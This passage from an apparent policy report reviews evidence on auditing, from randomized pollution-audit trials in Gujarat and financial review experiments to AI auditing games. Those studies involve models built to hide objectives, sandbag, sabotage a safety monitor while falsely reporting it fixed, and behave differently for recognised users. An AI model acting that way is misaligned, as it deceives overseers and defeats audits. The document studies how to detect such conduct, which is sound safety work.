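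In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) used a formal model to examine whether reputation is enough to discipline rating agencies. They recommend a different business model, called "platform-pays". According to Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, the value of a reputation changes over time with fee income, the chance of defaults and competition for analysts. AI auditors face similar conditions when demand for audits is high and developers can offer auditors' staff better-paid jobs.

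Under a ban on fees that depend on the result, like California's, an auditor can still hope to earn future fees from the company. To remove that incentive, someone other than the company would have to assign the auditor. The next section describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested changes of this kind.

Philanthropy and payments from AI companies fund most AI assessment organisations today, according to Brundage and colleagues. They suggest that regulators, business customers, insurers or an industry-wide levy could pay instead, and see insurers as natural clients because insurers need accurate estimates of risk. But they found little evidence on how well these alternatives work and don't recommend a particular one.

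*Insuring the Fallback* (2026), a model of insurance for services that rely on AI, gives a reason to doubt that insurers would pay for audits on their own. If an insurer charges every provider in a class the same premium, it profits from the safer ones, who pay more than their risk justifies. An audit that identified the safer providers would force the insurer to charge them less. If the insurer already sets premiums by each provider's record, the audit changes nothing for the providers it already certifies. In both cases the audit costs money, so in this model it is worth nothing to the insurer alone. Providers gain something from the audit, and their customers gain more.

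The result depends on how insurers set premiums. An insurer that can't yet estimate a frontier model's risk might still value an audit, but a law that relies on insurers to pay for audits should probably also require the audits.

### What to test

The models lead to predictions that experiments or records could contradict:

- Reviewers who see an earlier verdict will agree with it more often, including when it is wrong, than reviewers who judge first. A company could test this by hiding the first verdict from a random half of its second reviewers.
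- Each reviewer will find fewer planted flaws when they know that others are checking the same work. The models don't predict whether the whole team will find fewer, so an experiment should measure both.
- Waits will grow much faster than requests as auditors approach their capacity. Extra staff will increase throughput only if they join the slowest layer.
- At the same number of visits, companies will break fewer rules when they can't predict the visits. Higher fines will reduce violations more where the inspection rate is fixed than where auditors choose it.
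- Auditors will pass more unsafe releases when the client chooses and pays them, especially if it provides much of their income. The gap will narrow if someone else rechecks a random sample of their work and publishes the errors.

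## Controlled experiments on auditors in other fields

If the incentive model is right, auditors will excuse more problems when the client chooses and pays them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this on environmental audits of 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers randomly chose which plants got a new audit system and which kept the old one, so any later difference between the two groups probably came from the system.

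### Auditors the client doesn't choose

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to hire a private firm to audit them every year. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the state regulator. The old system already had three safeguards: auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, they could lose them for filing false reports, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row.

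Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

In 2009 and 2010, 233 of the plants came under the new system, which had four parts:

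- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the engineers would repeat.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

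The other 240 plants went on hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the engineers also took unannounced readings at a sample of these plants. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

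The table shows what changed under the new system. Pollution levels are in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely readings vary. The standard error measures how uncertain an estimate is, and an effect at least twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Outcome | Effect of the new system | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | −23 percentage points | 4 |
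| Auditors' readings compared with the engineers' | 0.21 SD higher | 0.07 |
| Actual pollution, all types | −0.21 SD | 0.10 |
| Actual water pollution | −0.30 SD | 0.16 |
| Actual air pollution | −0.05 SD | 0.06 |
| Readings actually within the limit | +3 percentage points | 3 |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, which made a report of compliance much more reliable. If auditors' mistakes always favoured the plant, about 34% of the "within the limit" readings were wrong under the old system and about 8% under the new one.

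Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new system, so the improvement didn't come only from recruiting more honest firms.

Pollution fell mostly at the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator punished them hardest. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times. The size of the average fall is uncertain because it partly depends on a few very high readings in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations.

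### Effects the trial cannot separate

Plants in the new system got randomly assigned auditors, central payment, a higher fee and repeat checks all at once, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. A developer that wants to keep choosing its auditor could argue that repeat checks alone would be enough, which the trial didn't test.

Duflo and colleagues argue that each part would probably be weak on its own. With a higher fee alone, auditors could keep the extra money without working harder, or pass some of it back to the plant. With repeat checks alone, a plant could still look for a lenient auditor, and a reputation for leniency would bring in business. Random assignment alone wouldn't help if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements. They also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit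 was reasonably high.

There is weaker evidence on two of the parts, accuracy pay and repeat checks. When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the new system rose by 0.26 SD (standard error 0.09) relative to the other plants. The timing suggests that accuracy pay helped, though something else may have changed at the same time. At plants under the old system, auditors also reported more accurately when engineers had recently checked one of their clients, which suggests that repeat checks have some effect of their own.

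Duflo and colleagues also describe a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more where the company-paid agency had more business at stake. This fits the theory that who pays affects the ratings, but the comparison was not randomized and the agencies may have differed in other ways.

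The new system doesn't seem to have reduced the number of audits. In the second year, 70% of plants in the new system submitted one, compared with 64% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The timetable stayed the same, with three visits a year and a report due the following February, so the trial can't show whether independent assignment would slow down an audit that has no fixed timetable. The new system cost more because the fee was nearly double the market price and the repeat checks had to be paid for too. The researchers tentatively put the total extra cost, including pollution controls, at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300.

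The failure of Gujarat's old system is as relevant to AI policy as the success of the new one. The old system certified auditors, rotated them and could revoke their certificates, yet many still filed false reports. California's new laws rely on registering auditors and banning fees that depend on the result. AI auditors may have more of a reputation to lose than a firm that charges a few hundred dollars per audit. Duflo and colleagues write that reputation can be a stronger incentive in markets with few auditors, but that recent American experience suggests it isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

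### More inspections, or better-chosen ones

The regulator in Gujarat also sends its own inspectors to plants, and the same researchers tested whether more visits would reduce pollution. J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary of the trial's design, says that 481 of 960 plants were randomly chosen for extra inspections. Each of these plants got at least one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, for an average of about three a year. The regulator couldn't choose which of them received the extra visits.

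Inspections more than doubled, but compliance rose only slightly. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) attributes this to poor targeting. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. The extra inspections were assigned at random and found fewer extreme violators. Because the regulator rarely imposed its harshest penalties for mild violations, many of the plants that received extra inspections may have had little to fear from them.

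The researchers fitted a mathematical model to the trial's data and estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate is less certain than the trial's direct result because it depends on the model's assumptions. The regulator had poor information about pollution, so its choices could have been better.

These results fit the theory that surprise checks deter violations. Auditors can choose where to look based on risk and still pick the date at random. An AI auditor might visit the team responsible for the most dangerous model several times a year without notice, and keep a few visits for randomly chosen teams in case the risk estimates are wrong.

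Software can check far more often than inspectors can. In *Enforcement and Deterrence with Certain Detection*, Browne, Gazze and colleagues (2021) worked with the city of Fresno, California, to study enforcement of its rules on outdoor water use. They randomly assigned all the city's households to automatic enforcement through smart meters or to visual inspection, and also varied the fines. Automatic enforcement led to about 138 times as many punishments, but violations fell by only 17% and water use by 3%. An AI developer that installs software to monitor its filter settings might likewise catch many more violations without preventing most of them.

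Workplace inspections in California had a clearer effect on safety. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the state had picked at random for a safety inspection with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that were not picked. According to a review by the US Department of Labor, the study compared how each group changed over time, which reduces the risk of mistaking an existing difference between the groups for an effect of the inspections.

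Levine (2012) told a US House committee that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. These figures imply that the average cost per injury fell by about 19%. Inspections may therefore have prevented serious injuries in particular, although changes in how workers claimed compensation could also explain part of the fall.

The researchers found no harm to firms' survival, sales or credit ratings, and no effect on employment or wages. A small effect is still possible. Few firms close in any given period, so a study of 818 workplaces could easily miss a slight increase in closures. But the result is evidence against the claim that inspections typically do serious damage to a business.

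The California trial compared workplaces picked for an inspection with workplaces that were not. In the Gujarat trial, the comparison plants still received the regulator's usual visits, and the worst polluters received many. A first inspection may well achieve more than an extra one, though California and Gujarat also differ in their industries, penalties and inspectors. If the same is true of AI, inspecting a developer for the first time would be worth more than adding a visit to one that auditors already know well. Neither trial tested whether longer inspections find more.

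### When a second reviewer adds something

Kent, Arnold and Schmee describe the traditional process for reviewing financial audit work. Junior staff carry out a test and record the evidence and their conclusion in working papers. A senior auditor reviews the papers and passes them to a manager, who passes them to a partner for final review. Most of the communication is in writing, much as it is when a developer's risk team reviews a capability report.

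*Error Detection by Industry‐Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review* (Owhoso, Messier and Lynch, 2002) found that audit seniors caught more mechanical errors, such as figures that don't add up, while managers caught more conceptual ones, such as an unsuitable accounting method. A team with both would therefore catch problems that either would miss alone.

However, the seniors and managers in these teams worked individually, and the researchers combined their results afterwards. A manager couldn't copy a senior's verdict or make less effort because a senior had already checked the work. Both could happen when a manager actually reviews work after a senior, so the second reviewer might add less than these results suggest.

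*An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review* tested a division of labour in which seniors look only for mechanical errors and managers only for conceptual ones. In the experiment, 35 managers and 39 seniors reviewed a realistic set of working papers. Half looked only for the kind of error assigned to their rank, and the rest looked for all errors.

According to a summary in the Journal of Accountancy, the specialised reviewers took longer on average and made more errors, and the researchers recommended that both ranks review everything. This is direct evidence on both speed and quality, and it suggests that narrowing a task doesn't always make it quicker. Perhaps the reviewers had to understand the whole file anyway and then spent extra time deciding which problems were theirs.

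Another possible explanation is that the specialised reviewers were slower because the task was unfamiliar, since surveys of audit practice suggest that reviews covering everything are common. All the participants also came from one firm. The result is still a reason for a developer to test a specialised review process before adopting it. If a security expert and a risk manager both review a release, it may be better for both to read the whole capability report than to split it between them.

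Earlier conclusions about risk can also affect how sceptical auditors are. *Fraud risk assessments and auditors' professional skepticism* reports an experiment with three groups of professional auditors: some were led to expect a low risk of fraud, some a moderate to high risk, and some had no information about the risk. Those expecting a low risk were the least sceptical when they later did the detailed work. Among seniors, a high-risk assessment made no difference compared with no assessment. A "low risk" label from a developer could therefore make auditors less careful, while a "high risk" label might not make experienced auditors more careful.

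### Checklists and open judgement

A checklist makes it harder to forget a step, but it may also draw attention away from problems that aren't on it. In *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, Asare and Wright (2004) gave 69 auditors a case based on a fraud that had led to action by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The auditors worked with or without a standard checklist of risk factors, and with or without a standard audit programme, which is a ready-made list of procedures. The researchers compared the auditors' plans with a benchmark approved by a panel of experts.

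Auditors with the checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than those without it, although the case was a real fraud. Perhaps a long list of mostly harmless answers reassured them. Those with the standard programme designed procedures that were less likely to uncover the fraud, and they were no more willing to consult a specialist. The experiment used a single case and divided 69 people between several conditions, so the size of the effects could be quite different elsewhere. The researchers measured the quality of the plans and the willingness to consult, but not how much time the tools might save.

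Auditors who rated the risk of fraud higher were keener to consult a fraud specialist but didn't plan more effective procedures themselves. A form that requires auditors to consult a specialist above a certain rating might therefore do more good than one that only requires a rating.

Field data show how often auditors change their plans after assessing risk. *Auditor identification of fraud risk factors* examined 202 clients of three large audit firms after a new standard on fraud took effect. Auditors changed their procedures or assigned more experienced staff in about 20% of audits in the first year and 31% in the second. Some of the other audits probably needed no change, so these figures don't show how many auditors ignored a warning.

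In an experiment with audit staff, *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy* confirmed earlier findings that auditors assess risk less accurately when their working papers already contain material from the previous year. Reusing last year's papers may save time, but it makes auditors more likely to miss what has changed. That would matter a great deal at a company that releases several models a year.

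Thibodeau's *Fraud Risk Assessment* summarises two experiments in which auditors assessed the risk of fraud better after reading a one-page account of a real fraud than with a traditional checklist. The stories seem to help novices organise their knowledge more like experts do. An equivalent for an AI audit might be a short account of how a company once missed a dangerous capability.

Standard methods did help detect false reporting in Gujarat. Auditors and engineers measured the same pollutants at the same points with the same procedures, so a large gap between their readings was good evidence that a report was false. The standard report form alone hadn't prevented false reports, because an auditor could fill it in without measuring anything.

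Standard forms therefore seem best suited to facts that someone else can check, such as which version of a model the evaluators tested or whether logging was on. Auditors probably need more freedom to find hidden problems. They could write down their own suspicions first and then use a checklist to see what they had forgotten, although none of these experiments tested that order.

### Applying the results to AI developers

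A trial like the one in Gujarat would be hard to repeat with frontier developers because there are so few of them. Suppose 12 companies took part, and six got an independently assigned auditor and six chose their own. If auditors wrongly passed two companies, there would be about a 23% chance that both had chosen their own auditor, which would make independent assignment look better even if it made no difference.

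Researchers could get more data by randomising parts of audits instead of whole companies. For example, a regulator could have a second team repeat a random fifth of the tests in every audit, and tell only some of the auditors in advance. If those auditors reported more problems than the others, that would be evidence that repeat checks work. However, tests at the same company aren't independent, so a hundred of them would provide less evidence than tests at a hundred separate companies.

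The Gujarat trial also relied on an agreed way to measure pollution and a legal limit for each pollutant, but two competent AI auditors can reach different results because one is better at getting a model to show its abilities. If auditors earned a bonus for matching a second team's results, as in Gujarat, both teams might choose conventional tests and miss the same unusual flaw. A bonus for finding problems that a second team could confirm would avoid this, though it might encourage auditors to report trivial problems.

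Some faults in AI systems are also hard to measure again. A smoking chimney will probably still smoke ten days later, but a developer may have changed its model or filters by then, and some faults appear only once in thousands of attempts. Keeping an exact copy of the model, its settings and the test logs would make many repeat checks possible, but it wouldn't preserve evidence that existed only at the time, such as how staff behaved under pressure before a launch.

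Outcomes are also harder to count for AI audits. Workplace injuries are common enough for researchers to detect a 9% fall, but the catastrophes that AI audits are meant to prevent are so rare that years without one would show little about whether the audits worked. Researchers would have to count more frequent events, such as safeguard failures or serious flaws found after an audit missed them.

Assigning auditors at random every year could also waste a lot of work. An auditor in Gujarat needed about three days on site, but one at a frontier developer may need weeks to learn how the company operates. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in such complex settings. A regulator, rather than the developer, could choose the auditor for a three-year term, so the auditor would have to learn the company only once per term. The regulator could pay the auditor from a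 levy on developers and have another team repeat some of its work.

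## Controlled experiments on audits of AI models

In an auditing game, researchers know which flaw they planted, so they can measure the auditors' detection rate directly. A typical game has four steps:

1. One team trains a model to have a flaw, such as secretly favouring one country, and checks that the model now behaves that way.
2. The team usually also trains the model not to admit the flaw when someone asks about it.
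3. Auditors who don't know what the flaw is receive the model, a set of tools and a time limit.
4. The auditors report what they think is wrong, and a referee compares this with what the first team planted.

Some games also include sound models, so that the researchers can count false alarms.

### Games with human auditors

Several later experiments build on a game from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that scores answers as a stand-in for human judgement. Reward models make mistakes; one might overrate long answers, for example. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit such mistakes and hide that it was doing so, and four human teams investigated it (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*).

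Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. A team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that had only an API failed, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

This result supports deeper access, but only one team had the API alone, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky than the others. If one of the four teams was bound to fail for an unrelated reason, there was a 25% chance that it would be this one. The comparison also can't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference, which matters to a developer willing to share only one of them.

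The UK's AI Security Institute and its partners ran a harder game (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). One team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging on some tests, and three were not sandbagging but could have harmless quirks that made them look suspicious. The auditors had 160 person-hours, about a week's work for four people. They could read transcripts, vary the prompts, and use probes, which are small programs that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception.

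The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three sound ones, so a developer that acted on their report would have investigated mostly the wrong models. The probes correctly pointed to deception in one sandbagging model but also raised false alarms, and the auditors found it hard to know when to trust them.

The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, but were not told how they had done so far. When they trained a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question, it began to perform at its full ability. This exposed the sandbagging model they had missed. However, the same training raised the scores of some models that were not sandbagging, and the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly, slightly fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from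 random guessing.

The training result is more encouraging than the score for a developer choosing safeguards, because if a single worked answer brings out a model's full ability, the developer can measure that ability without first deciding whether the model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this approach in the short term, but they warn that a model that underperforms as part of its own strategy might be harder to correct than the ones they built.

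In a practice game with simpler models, the auditors still missed one sandbagging model but did better, even though they had only 40 person-hours and no access to the models' internals. How well the other team hid the flaw therefore seems to have mattered more than the hours available. Nobody has run the same game with different time limits, which would show how much a longer testing window helps.

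### Automated auditors

Researchers can measure an AI agent's success rate by having it play the same game many times, since it starts afresh each time. Human auditors can't replay a game once they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave Anthropic's investigator agent the game that Marks and colleagues had devised. The agent solved it 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and tended to stick to its early guesses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

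If the agents' attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of n agents found the answer would be:

1 − 0.87^n

That is about 43% for four agents and 75% for ten. But someone still has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. Running more agents may also help less than the formula implies if they make the same errors, as Li and Hai's AI reviewers did.

AuditBench is a larger test, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations or steering users towards an emotional attachment. The researchers planted each behaviour by training some versions on example conversations and others on documents that described it. They also trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

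The investigating agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In each investigation, it wrote about 25,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and then made ten guesses. Another AI model counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations. The table shows some of the results. The "helper" is a separate AI model that writes many varied prompts for the agent.

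| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus having the model continue a piece of raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus choosing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus any one of these three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat, plus summaries of test conversations from the auditing program Petri | 30.9% |
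| Chat, plus adjusting the model's internals to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best techniques outperformed ordinary chat only when a helper supplied the prompts. Without the helper, the agent never tried text continuation in two-thirds of the investigations where it was available.

Some tools made the audits worse. Agents that read the Petri summaries tested the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of those given summaries used their tests on ideas from the summaries. The experiments with checklists and last year's working papers suggest that human auditors can have a similar problem with ready-made material. The honesty adjustment often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and agents wasted time following up these false confessions.

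The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but 22.2% for models that had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training. An auditor who quoted only the first figure would greatly overstate how well the method detects well-hidden flaws.

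AuditBench doesn't provide a false alarm rate, because every model in it has a planted behaviour. Its scoring is also lenient, because the agent gets ten guesses. A real auditor who made ten accusations against a company, nine of them wrong, would waste a lot of staff time and probably lose some goodwill.

### How much does deeper access help?

Goyal and colleagues separately varied access to the model's internals, the number of queries, and the size of the auditor's detection program. They measured detection as the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen problem case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

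One task was to tell whether a language model's reply was a lie. These models process text in a series of layers, and an auditor with enough access can read the activity in each one. Lie detectors given 3,000 example conversations but no access to the layers scored 0.90 on average. With access to only the layer closest to the output, they scored 0.92 after 100 conversations and 0.98 after 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. A developer worried about secrecy could therefore give auditors most of the benefit by sharing only one layer.

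However, the detectors did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lies. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on to 0.67 on other kinds. On one kind, in which a model under pressure chose a different answer than it normally would, the detectors for two of the language models did no better than guessing. More data usually slightly lowered scores on new kinds of lies, perhaps because the detectors had learned details specific to the training examples. Auditors rarely know in advance what kind of deception to expect, so 0.67 may be the more realistic figure.

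The other two tasks used small classifiers, simpler models that sort cases into two categories. When auditors measured whether a classifier treated two groups of people differently, extra queries helped them much more than access to its internals, because the difference was already visible in its answers. But when a dishonest developer substituted the answer to a different question, a detector that saw only the answers could do no better than guess. Access to the internals raised the detector's score in steps, and in this task the layer closest to the input also helped.

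The table compares the main results on access.

| Experiment | Less access | More access |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, hidden objective | API only: the one team failed | The other three teams succeeded |
| Taylor and colleagues, sandbagging | No training of the models: 1 of 5 correct | Training allowed, with 80 extra hours: 2 of 5 correct |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, behaviour learned from documents, weaker training against confessing | Chat: 40.2% | Chat and internals: 46.9% |
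| The same, behaviour learned from conversations | Chat: 33.5% | Chat and internals: 34.4% |
| The same, stronger training against confessing | Chat alone | Chat and internals: about 4 points lower |
| Goyal and colleagues, familiar kind of lie | Text and word probabilities: 0.90 | One internal layer as well: 0.98 |

These results don't support a single figure for how much deeper access helps. Access to a model's internals seems to help most when the model's answers look normal and the auditors know what they are looking for. When a flaw shows up in the answers, better prompts may help more. For example, one AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treated everyone else normally. None of the tools that read or adjusted its internals helped. Having it write the user's next message exposed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations, because the model often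 invented users who worked at Anthropic.

The AuditBench results may also understate how much access to a model's internals would help a skilled human or a more capable agent. Raw readings from inside a model are long and noisy, and Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter them several times before the agent could use them. In one case the readings pointed to the format of programming competitions, which was closely related to the planted behaviour, cheating on programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Auditors who ask for white-box access should therefore plan for the time and expertise needed to interpret what they get.

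A developer can also offer useful access without handing over its weights. The three best AuditBench techniques needed no access to the model's internals, only more control over the prompt than an ordinary chat window gives.

### When people must check the findings

Anthropic tested a combination of human and automated auditing on models that sabotaged the company's work. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three saboteurs and added two models that were not saboteurs. In one test, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It stopped the monitor from detecting misbehaviour and reported that the problem was fixed.

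An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to review the results. He correctly identified all five models and was more than 97% sure about the saboteurs.

The agent's own report identified only one of the three. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always noted the sabotage, but it lost this evidence when it combined thousands of summaries, partly because all five models misbehaved in minor ways. Averages can hide a serious problem. For example, if ten conversations out of 2,100 score 10 for misbehaviour instead of 2, the average rises by only 0.04. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself.

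Reading all 2,100 conversations at two minutes each would have taken him 70 hours, and in two hours he could have read about 60. The agent's scores saved him a lot of time by showing him where to look. But if he had read only its overall report, he might have passed two saboteurs.

The test was easy because these saboteurs were not trying to hide, and it included only three of them. A method that caught 70% of such models would still catch all three about a third of the time. However, Treutlein and colleagues say the agent would have succeeded alone if the sound models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released ones.

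Automation can greatly increase how fast auditors run tests and sort the results, but it speeds up reaching conclusions much less. Suppose agents investigate 20 models overnight and list ten suspicions about each. If a person needs an hour to check each suspicion, checking them all takes 200 hours, or five working weeks. Using more agents would lengthen the list without completing more audits, because human review is the slowest step. To complete more audits, the auditors would need fewer false suspicions or evidence that is quicker to check, such as a conversation in which the model deletes a file it should have kept.

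Checking only what the agents flag isn't enough, since they can also miss things. Bricken and colleagues report that Anthropic's red-teaming agent found seven of ten planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations in parallel. Another of its agents writes new tests, and 88% of these measured what they were supposed to, so a person would still have to find the other 12%.

The number of test runs also affects which behaviours an audit finds. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) used an AI auditor to try to reproduce the four steps of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, an AI company. Some steps took far more attempts than others. An audit that tests every behaviour the same number of times may therefore find common behaviours but miss rare ones, and its report should include the number of runs.

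### Models that respond to who is asking

All these tests assume that a model behaves the same way for an auditor as for other people. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published evidence against this assumption in *User awareness in frontier models*, a study done with Transluce, an independent AI research lab. They gave Anthropic's Claude the same tasks under 280 user identities, in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, unknown people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. Claude saw each user's email address and a short note with their name and work.

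Claude predicted its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded answers, and handled requests that might be harmful. The user's identity was irrelevant to all of these tasks. The table compares the well-known people in AI with ordinary users.

| Measure | Average change |
|---|---|
| Confidence that it would act as it had said | −1.4 percentage points |
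| Estimated chance of solving a hard problem | −1.5 percentage points |
| Grade given to an answer, out of 10 | −0.11 points |
| How often it reasoned before stating its confidence in the dilemmas | +4.0 percentage points |

The average effects are small, but some individuals had a larger effect. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5.0 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. When the user appeared to be another well-known person in AI, Claude was 14 points more suspicious than it was with an ordinary user.

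The researchers also tried Askell's identity on 24 models from six families. Confidence fell in 22 of them, and in 16 the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. When they repeated the main study with GLM-5.2, a model from another developer, the average effects were similar, but the largest changes came from different people's identities, so auditors can't simply keep a list of names to avoid.

Auditors would also struggle to spot the effect by reading the model's reasoning. Claude mentioned the user's identity in only 0.84% of trials in the main study. Some older models mentioned it far more often, but the newest Claude and GPT models almost never did, even though their behaviour still changed.

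There are reasons not to exaggerate this effect. Rates of outright refusal hardly changed. The researchers ran a small pilot first, then scaled up the tasks that showed an effect. They dropped others, including one that asked the model a more clear-cut question, whether other models had cheated. They also mostly measured answers to fixed prompts, not how well a model did long, real tasks. A shift of one or two points would rarely change an audit's conclusion unless a result was very close to a threshold.

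Even so, an embedded assessor who tests a model from a company email account may not see exactly what customers see. If an auditor repeats a developer's test and gets a slightly different score, the account name could partly explain it. Auditors could run important tests under several realistic identities and report any differences. Invented companies and names may not be enough, because the largest effects came from people the model could recognise.

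Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that they are watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling real conversations doesn't let auditors anticipate new problems. Samples could help auditors check whether test results match the model's behaviour in ordinary use, but auditors would still need tests for dangers no customer has run into yet.

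### Planted flaws and real ones

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that auditing games have often gone well but that it is unclear how far their results apply to real audits. A planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one because teams usually add it in a short burst of extra training, which can leave clear traces inside the model. A natural flaw might develop gradually and have less obvious effects. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor searched for gender and race biases that researchers had planted in medical models. When the auditor had no access to a model's internals, its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the model put its bias into words. A natural bias that a model never puts into words could be much harder to find.

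Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. In the sandbagging game, one team deliberately built models to defeat the other. That is a fair test of auditing a dishonest developer, but it may be too severe for auditing an honest one whose model developed a flaw unintentionally.

Some models may rarely show the flaw planted in them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models for whether each clearly showed its planted behaviour in situations that should trigger it, and only seven passed. If an agent fails to find a behaviour that a model rarely shows, the failure may be partly due to the benchmark. These 13 models don't appear to be the ones used for the main AuditBench results. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all of their models showed the planted behaviour more than the original model did.

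Auditors in a game also know that it is a game, so they expect to find something and may search harder than they would in their tenth routine audit of the same company. They have no client to please or launch date to meet.

None of these games included a company, so the auditors had no staff to interview, no decision records to read and no executive who might have overruled a risk team. The results therefore don't show how well an audit would detect governance failures. Researchers could test that by planting flaws in the files of an invented developer, such as two launches with no risk recommendation, and having people play its staff. Asare and Wright did something similar on a small scale when they gave financial auditors a case based on a real fraud.

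## Natural experiments on deadlines, workload and reports

Drug reviewers, patent examiners and accountants regularly work to deadlines, unlike auditors in a game, who have no launch date. Sometimes a new law changes how long these professionals have, or a schedule gives them less time for some cases than for others, and researchers can then compare the quality of the work. This is called a natural experiment because something outside the professionals' control changes their working conditions, although nobody assigns the cases at random.

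Suppose a law gives auditors 15 fewer days to audit large companies but not small ones. Serious errors in accounts then rise from 10 to 14 per 100 at large companies and from 10 to 11 per 100 at small ones. Something that affected both groups, such as a recession, probably caused the rise at small companies. The estimated effect of the shorter deadline is therefore 4 − 1 = 3 more errors per 100.

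This estimate assumes that large companies would otherwise have changed as much as small ones did. If the same law also made large companies' accounts more complicated, the estimate would include the effect of that change as well as the deadline's. Other natural experiments compare the same person's work under different conditions, or decisions made just before a deadline with those made at other times. Comparisons around a deadline need particular care because decision-makers can choose which cases to finish in time.

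### Do deadlines lower quality?

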